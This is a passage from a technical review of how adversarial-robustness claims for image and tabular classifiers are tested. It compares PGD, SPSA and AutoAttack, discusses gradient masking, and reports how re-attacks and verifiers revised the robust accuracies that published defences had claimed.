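SPSA was weaker than PGD on the Gaussian-kernel SVMs at every budget. At 8/255 on Fashion-MNIST, SPSA left 77.3% of images unbroken, while PGD left 50.7%. Yadav and colleagues take this as confirmation that the SVMs have no gradient masking.

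This result shows that the SVM's gradients are better than noisy estimates of them. If SPSA had broken many more images than PGD, that would have proved that PGD's gradients were misleading. But the result doesn't show that either attack came close to the worst case, because SPSA is also a local search. On the two-point SVM with a = 0.001, the score is lower at −0.501 than at −0.499, so SPSA moves left, which is the wrong direction, just as PGD does.

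SPSA was also too weak here to reveal moderate errors in PGD's results. With 784 pixels and 16 random vectors, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is typically about √(16/799), or 0.14, so most of each estimate is noise. If PGD had missed breakable images amounting to ten percentage points of accuracy, SPSA could easily have missed them too. The most useful evidence would be an image that SPSA broke and PGD did not, which overall accuracies don't show. One such image would prove that PGD had missed a breakable image, even if PGD broke many more images in total.

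### A kernel model on which PGD fails badly

The same check found a failure of more than 60 percentage points on another kernel model, a random-feature classifier for the Laplacian kernel. A random-feature classifier approximates a kernel machine by a weighted sum of waves with random frequencies, which is faster to evaluate when the training set is large. The Laplacian kernel falls off with distance instead of squared distance, and its frequencies come from a heavy-tailed distribution, so some are extremely high.

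On a Laplacian random-feature classifier with 50,000 features, trained on KMNIST, the two attacks left the following robust accuracies.

| Budget | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 87.2% | 77.1% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 20/255 | 81.1% | 8.6% |
| 40/255 | 71.2% | 8.1% |

This can happen when the score contains a fast, shallow wave. Suppose the attacker wants to lower the score 1 − x + 0.001 sin(10,000x). The wave hardly changes the score, so the attacker should increase x. But the slope is −1 + 10 cos(10,000x), which has the wrong sign at about 47% of points. SPSA with a = 0.001 compares points several wavelengths apart, and its estimate always lies between −1.54 and −0.46, so it has the right sign everywhere.

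Gaussian random features have far fewer extreme frequencies, and Yadav and colleagues found no such reversal for them. On Fashion-MNIST at 8/255, accuracy was 42.9% under PGD and 49.2% under SPSA. An exact Gaussian-kernel SVM has no random waves, so this particular failure does not carry over to it. The failure still shows that a kernel model can look highly robust under PGD when it isn't, and that not every kernel model has the smooth loss surface Yadav and colleagues expect.

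### Two readings of a short length scale

Yadav and colleagues report that shortening a kernel's length scale σ, which describes its width, raises measured robustness. For the Gaussian kernel, γ = 1/(2σ²), so a shorter length scale means a larger γ. They tested kernel ridge regression, which minimises squared error, and the trend was clear mainly for the Laplacian kernel. For the Gaussian kernel, the effect was less regular and depended on the data.

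This agrees with Han and Rubinstein's finding that gradient descent fails more often as γ rises. Yadav and colleagues cite that finding as evidence that less smooth kernels are substantially more robust. But Han and Rubinstein write that they are not suggesting that a larger γ induces robustness, and their own ratio attack broke every MNIST image at every γ they tried. Their results fit a different explanation, that a large γ mainly makes adversarial examples harder for gradient descent to find.

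For Gaussian kernel logistic regression, Yadav and colleagues searched σ between 0.5 and 4, which corresponds to γ between 2 and 0.03. If they scaled the pixels in the same way as Han and Rubinstein, this range includes the γ values from 0.05 to 0.5 at which Han and Rubinstein's plain gradient descent began to fail on most MNIST digits. PGD and AutoPGD are stronger attacks than plain descent, so they may do better at those values. Running the ratio attack on the same kernel machines would be an easy test.

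A larger γ can also increase or decrease the true distance to the boundary. In the example with bumps at 0 and 2, the boundary stays in place only because b = 0. With b = −0.1, the region of the positive class shrinks to an island around 0 as γ grows. Its edge is 1.5 from the centre at γ = 1 but only 0.15 at γ = 100, so the class becomes less robust and descent finds the edge easily. With b = 0.1, the region of the negative class shrinks instead, and inputs of the positive class end up farther from the boundary.

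### Lower bounds for Gaussian-kernel SVMs

Proofs of robustness could show how much of the measured robustness is real. A simple one uses the greatest possible slope. A bump of height α is nowhere steeper than α√(2γ/e), where e is about 2.72, so the slope of the whole score is at most √(2γ/e) times the sum of all the weights. An input with a positive score f(x) is therefore safe within an L2 distance of

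f(x) / (√(2γ/e) Σαᵢ)

For the example with bumps at 0 and 2, b = 0 and an original input of −0.2, the true distance is 1.2 for every γ. The bound is 0.77 at γ = 0.4, 0.56 at γ = 1, 0.12 at γ = 10 and 0.001 at γ = 100. Gradient descent finds the boundary at γ = 0.4 but fails from γ = 1 upwards. A larger γ therefore weakens both the bound and the attack.

Verifiers for SVMs use tighter bounds. Francesco Ranzato and Marco Zanella published one in 2019 that handles Gaussian kernels and tested it on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It computes a range for the score over the whole allowed region, first with interval arithmetic and then with expressions that track how each intermediate result depends on each pixel. The second method avoids some of the looseness that arises when different bumps take their extreme values at different inputs. A later verifier by Liu and colleagues bounds the score through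 a Lagrangian dual, a related optimisation problem in which every feasible choice of variables gives a valid lower bound. Both verifiers are incomplete, meaning they can fail to certify an input that is robust.

Interval bounds on the SVM's score are hard to keep tight for images when γ is large. Suppose an MNIST image is at an L1 distance of 100 from a support vector, and each pixel can change by 0.01. The squared Euclidean distance between them can then grow by up to 2 × 0.01 × 100 + 784 × 0.01², or about 2.08. This lowers the kernel value by at most 10% when γ = 0.05, but by up to 65% when γ = 0.5. Interval arithmetic has to assume that the kernel value falls for every support vector with a positive weight and rises for every one with a negative weight, so at the larger γ, much smaller perturbations are enough to stop it from determining the sign of the score.

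The share of inputs that a verifier certifies as robust would limit how much PGD can overstate robust accuracy, but only if both results are for the same SVM, norm and budget. Exact search could then determine the robustness of inputs that PGD fails to break and the verifier fails to certify, at least on small problems. Blaas and colleagues have searched over up to ten pixels on Gaussian process classifiers, which suggests that a comparison with PGD at that scale is already feasible.

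## Repeated attacks on published defences

Most published defences protect networks too large for exact search, so researchers test them by attacking them again. They take a model whose designers reported high robust accuracy, attack it with a better-suited search, and record how far that accuracy falls. This works on a network of any size, but it gives only a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy, which a later attack may lower further.

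Some designers had tested their models only with a single-step attack, or with adversarial examples made for a different model. PGD was the stronger attack that exposed the weakness, so the drop in accuracy for those models doesn't measure PGD's error.

### Masked gradients in 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. They identified three causes of gradient masking and a way to overcome each.

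- Some defences contain an operation with no useful slope, such as rounding. The attack runs the operation normally when it computes the loss, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient.
- Some defences change the input or the network at random. The attack averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Some defences clean the image with a long inner computation, through which gradients vanish or explode. The attack rewrites the problem in other variables or approximates the gradient of the inner computation.

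Suppose a defence rounds x to the nearest tenth and then computes the score 1 − 2x. The true gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD starting at x = 0.2 never moves. If the attack leaves the rounding out of the gradient calculation, the gradient is −2 and PGD moves right to an adversarial example just beyond 0.55.

The table gives robust accuracy before and after the new attacks.

| Defence | Data | Designers' figure | After re-attack |
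|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards likelier ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

The L∞ budget was 0.031, or about 8/255, in every row. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. In the designers' own tests, adversarial examples made for another network lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained version to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%. This was an early sign of trouble, because an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it.

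This version was also less robust than a network with plain adversarial training, with 30% accuracy under attack compared with 47%. It had been trained on adversarial examples from its designers' weak attack, which did not make it robust to a stronger one.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, mainly with SPSA, the gradient-free attack later used as a check on kernel machines. In their replication, PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy against single-step adversarial examples made for the undefended network. SPSA lowered this to about 10%.

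Their most extreme case needed only ordinary PGD, not a gradient-free attack. A "guided denoiser", a network that cleans images before classification, had won a competition in which attackers had no access to the model. It kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet when the attacker made adversarial examples for the classifier alone. PGD on the denoiser and classifier together lowered this to 0%. The original evaluation had attacked the wrong model, so the 75-point drop doesn't measure how often PGD fails.

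Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defences, that by early 2019 most papers proposing defences were quickly shown to be wrong. Better guidelines helped, but Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow them could get the evaluation wrong.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that would work on new defences without expert tuning. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

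- AutoPGD with cross-entropy loss
- AutoPGD with the DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores
- FAB, which follows gradients to look for the closest adversarial example
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 networks from recent papers, 43 trained for L∞ budgets and 6 for L2. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8, but the median among the 46 networks in the main results was about 4 points.

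The one exception differed by only 0.03 points. Its designers had used a PGD variant with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which took far more computation than AutoAttack.

The next table shows which attacks exposed four of the networks. All figures are robust accuracies in per cent under L∞.

| Network | Published | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, DLR | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
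| CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| CIFAR-10, trained with a substitute for cross-entropy | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| MNIST, certified training | 96.38 | 95.32 | 94.88 | 93.97 | 93.96 |

On the second network, AutoPGD failed to break 89% of images with the cross-entropy loss but broke all of them with the DLR loss. Across all the networks, it fell as far as 89 points behind the best attack with cross-entropy, but never more than 12 points behind with DLR.

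A verifier can prove that the MNIST network in the last row has a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Its true robust accuracy is therefore between 93.32% and 93.96%, so the published figure was 2.4 to 3.1 points too high. No such lower bound is available for the CIFAR-10 networks in the table, so AutoAttack may overstate their robustness by more than it does for the MNIST network.

Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomised defences, averaging each gradient over 20 draws. Robust accuracy fell in every test, and by more than 10 points in seven of them.

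### How an attack exposed k-winners-take-all

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, argue that no fixed set of attacks is enough to test a defence. They chose 13 defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Almost all the designers had already tried attacks meant to account for their defence, but many had reused an attack built for an earlier one.

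One of the 13, k-winners-take-all, replaces the ReLU with a rule that keeps only the k largest outputs in a layer and sets the others to zero. With k = 1, the outputs (3, 2.9, 1) become (3, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the second output to 3.1, the layer passes on (0, 3.1, 0) instead. The network's scores therefore jump after very small changes to the image. The designers introduced these jumps to make gradients useless to an attacker. They claimed 50.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

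Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD with 400 steps instead of the 40 the defence's designers had used. The loss fluctuated strongly without reliably improving, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the margin along a random direction from an image. The margin stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level, and jumped again, all while the input changed by no more than 0.1%.

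A one-dimensional score shows why the slope misleads the attack:

f(x) = 1 + x − 0.2⌊10x⌋

Here ⌊10x⌋ is 10x rounded down to a whole number. Between jumps the slope is +1, so an attacker who follows it to lower the score moves left. But the score drops by 0.2 at every multiple of 0.1, so it falls overall as x increases, and at x = 1.1 it is −0.1. Comparing the scores 0.3 to the right and 0.3 to the left of any point gives a slope of −1, so the attacker correctly moves right.

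The successful attack used this idea, estimating an average slope at each of 100 steps from 20,000 random changes whose typical size matched the budget. It reduced robust accuracy from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. The formula printed in the paper averages the gradients at the changed points, but the text describes a black-box attack that compares the model's outputs. The difference matters because in the example above an average of gradients would still be +1 everywhere.

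AutoAttack only partly exposed the same defence. It left 18.5% accuracy on the network that Croce and Hein tested. Square Attack caused most of the drop in accuracy, and FAB broke no images. The two studies may have used differently trained networks, but the gap between their results supports the case for adapting the attack to the defence. Adversarial training without the k-winners-take-all activation kept about 44% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the activation appears to have made the network less robust.

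Another of the 13 defences failed when the attack's objective changed. It rejected images whose class scores changed unusually under random noise, and its designers claimed to detect 71.4% of adversarial examples. PGD normally makes the model extremely confident in a wrong class, which made its images easy to detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to match the scores of an ordinary image from another class. The detector with one source of noise then caught 17% of the adversarial examples, and it caught none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

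### Telling a failed search from a robust model

A low success rate can mean a robust model or a poor attack, and several tests help to distinguish them. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
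- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

In the unlimited-budget test, the attacker can change an image without limit. It can therefore replace the image with one of another class, so robust accuracy must be 0%. For pixels between 0 and 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image a single label, so robust accuracy on ten balanced classes can't exceed 10%. One of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied had failed this kind of test in its own paper, where attacks with a budget of 0.5 on MNIST did not reduce accuracy to 0%.

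Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. On the earlier SVM with bumps at 0 and 2, γ = 1 and b = −0.1, PGD started at −0.2 moves left. With no limit on the perturbation, it succeeds just beyond −1.5 and so passes the test. With a budget of 1.2, it stops at −1.4, where the score is still positive at 0.04, and misses the adversarial examples on the right, from about 0.93 to 1.

The loss curve in this example also looks as it should when an attack has had enough steps, improving steadily and then levelling off. A curve that still rises or fluctuates at the end, as in the k-winners-take-all experiment, means that the search needs more steps or a better direction.

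Random sampling would find adversarial inputs for this SVM, because they make up about 3% of the allowed interval, but it can easily fail on images, where that share may be far smaller.

Black-box checks can also fail. The success of an attack that makes adversarial examples on a substitute model depends on how closely that model resembles the target. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the best of these attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. Gradient-free attacks query the target directly, but a local one such as SPSA can fail in the same way as PGD, as it did on the two-point SVM.

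Attacks that rely on gradients can fail almost completely on models other than neural networks. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked XGBoost, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, on data about phishing websites. The black-box attack ZOO estimates gradients from small differences in the loss, but XGBoost's score is constant over whole regions and jumps at their edges. Accuracy averaged 98.0% under ZOO over the budgets tested, almost the same as with no attack, and 36.2% under Square Attack. In a separate run, increasing ZOO's iterations from 20 to 200 made no difference.

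In a 2022 paper on indicators of attack failure, Maura Pintor and colleagues automated several of these checks. Five of their six indicators flag unusable gradients, unstable predictions, incomplete optimisation, adversarial examples that fail to transfer from a substitute model, and attacks that fail even without a budget limiting the perturbation. The sixth catches a programming fault where the attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later point that the model labels correctly. Each flag has a corresponding repair, such as more steps or a different loss. But for the SVM above with a budget of 1.2, the gradients are usable, the predictions are stable, the loss settles, and the attack succeeds when the budget is removed, so the indicators would probably raise no flag.

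Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that their five signs may miss some cases of gradient masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat them as a sufficient test, especially for defences that add random noise.

### A step too small to reach the limit

The first of the five signs can also appear on a model with usable gradients. In a 2026 conference paper, Rajhans and Khawarev found PGD weaker than the fast gradient sign method on two security datasets. In a follow-up, they varied the step size to find out why.

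One dataset consisted of 82,332 records of normal and malicious network traffic from UNSW-NB15, of which they kept a fifth for testing. The classifier was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. They scaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1 and used ten L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.30. PGD always took ten steps. The last column gives accuracy averaged over the budgets, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

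| Attack | Step size | Farthest ten steps can move a feature | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | full budget | 0.30 (one step) | 0.713 |
| PGD | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0.30 (the budget) | 0.679 |
| PGD | 0.10 | 0.30 (the budget) | 0.674 |

With their customary step of 0.01, PGD was weaker than the single-step attack. From 0.05 upwards it was stronger, as expected.

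Rajhans and Khawarev blame the projection, which they think limits PGD at small budgets but not at 0.30. They treat ten steps of 0.01 as adding up to 0.30, but the total is only 0.10. The attack could therefore reach the edge of the allowed region at small budgets but not at the six budgets above 0.10. This limit also explains why the results improve quickly up to a step size of 0.05 and then barely change.

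They describe the effect as specific to tabular data scaled in this way, but the same arithmetic applies to images. They recommend setting the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps. With that step size, the attack can reach the edge of the allowed region only if it never changes direction, so a somewhat larger one is safer.

The figures come from single runs. The highest, 0.776, is slightly above the 0.774 accuracy the paper reports for the network without any attack, which is impossible on the same test inputs. The paper attributes such differences to different test samples. This makes small differences doubtful, but not the steady improvement as the step grows.

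### Attack software and the public leaderboard

An attack can also fail because of the software that runs it. AttackBench, a framework that Antonio Emanuele Cinà and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, giving each the same limit on queries to the model. Only a few consistently did well, and programming problems kept many from finding better solutions or from running at all. AttackBench scores each attack against the best result that any tested attack found for the same image, so a perfect score doesn't mean that the attack found the true minimum.

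RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, made AutoAttack the standard test. By late 2022 it listed more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It shows each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack. The second figure is needed because designers may build models that resist a fixed test but not other attacks.

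AutoAttack is still commonly used. Valentim and colleagues used it for their final evaluation in 2026 and counted almost 100 RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10 under L∞.

### Where stronger attacks change little

On networks with plain adversarial training, better attacks have usually lowered the accuracy measured with PGD by only a few points. Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences and could not invalidate the claims for the two that were adversarially trained networks. In the AutoAttack study, accuracy under attack on a CIFAR-10 network with plain adversarial training fell by 3.0 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. AutoPGD with cross-entropy alone accounted for 2.3 of those points, so most of the drop came from running the same search better.

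Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to look for masking on such a network. Its accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed in only 0.2% of cases. They call this "far from conclusive" but count it as evidence that PGD is nearly optimal on ordinary differentiable image classifiers.

More recent networks show a similar gap. Valentim and colleagues adversarially trained two CIFAR-10 architectures ten times each and attacked them under L∞ with 20-step PGD and AutoAttack. Average accuracy was 50.75% under PGD and 47.13% under AutoAttack on one architecture, and 44.69% and 40.40% on the other. These percentages count only images the network labelled correctly before the attack. Over the whole test set, the differences are about 3.1 and 3.6 points. On the second architecture, FAB and Square Attack contributed less than 0.1 points, so nearly all of AutoAttack's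 improvement over PGD came from its two versions of AutoPGD.

These small drops are still not proof, because most of the attacks follow gradients and can miss the same adversarial examples. They also depend on plain training, since the adversarially trained versions of thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all lost about 50 points.

The large drops don't show how wrong PGD is on a typical network, because attackers often choose defences that look suspicious. Uesato and colleagues picked several that they expected to hide adversarial examples, plus adversarial training, which they didn't suspect of this. Tramèr and colleagues chose accepted papers that illustrated different ideas and left out defences they expected to fail in the same way as another. They kept every defence they had selected, whatever the result, but 13 failures out of 13 still don't give the failure rate among all defences.

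The other two studies chose defences less selectively. Athalye and colleagues took every defence from one conference that met their conditions, and found that seven of the nine had masked gradients. Croce and Hein tested far more models, but had to leave some out because the designers did not reply or could not supply a model or code. Robust accuracy fell by no more than about 10 points for 36 of their 49 networks. Their sample still consists of defences whose designers had a reason to report high robustness, and the attacks those designers had used ranged from weak ones to PGD with 180 restarts.
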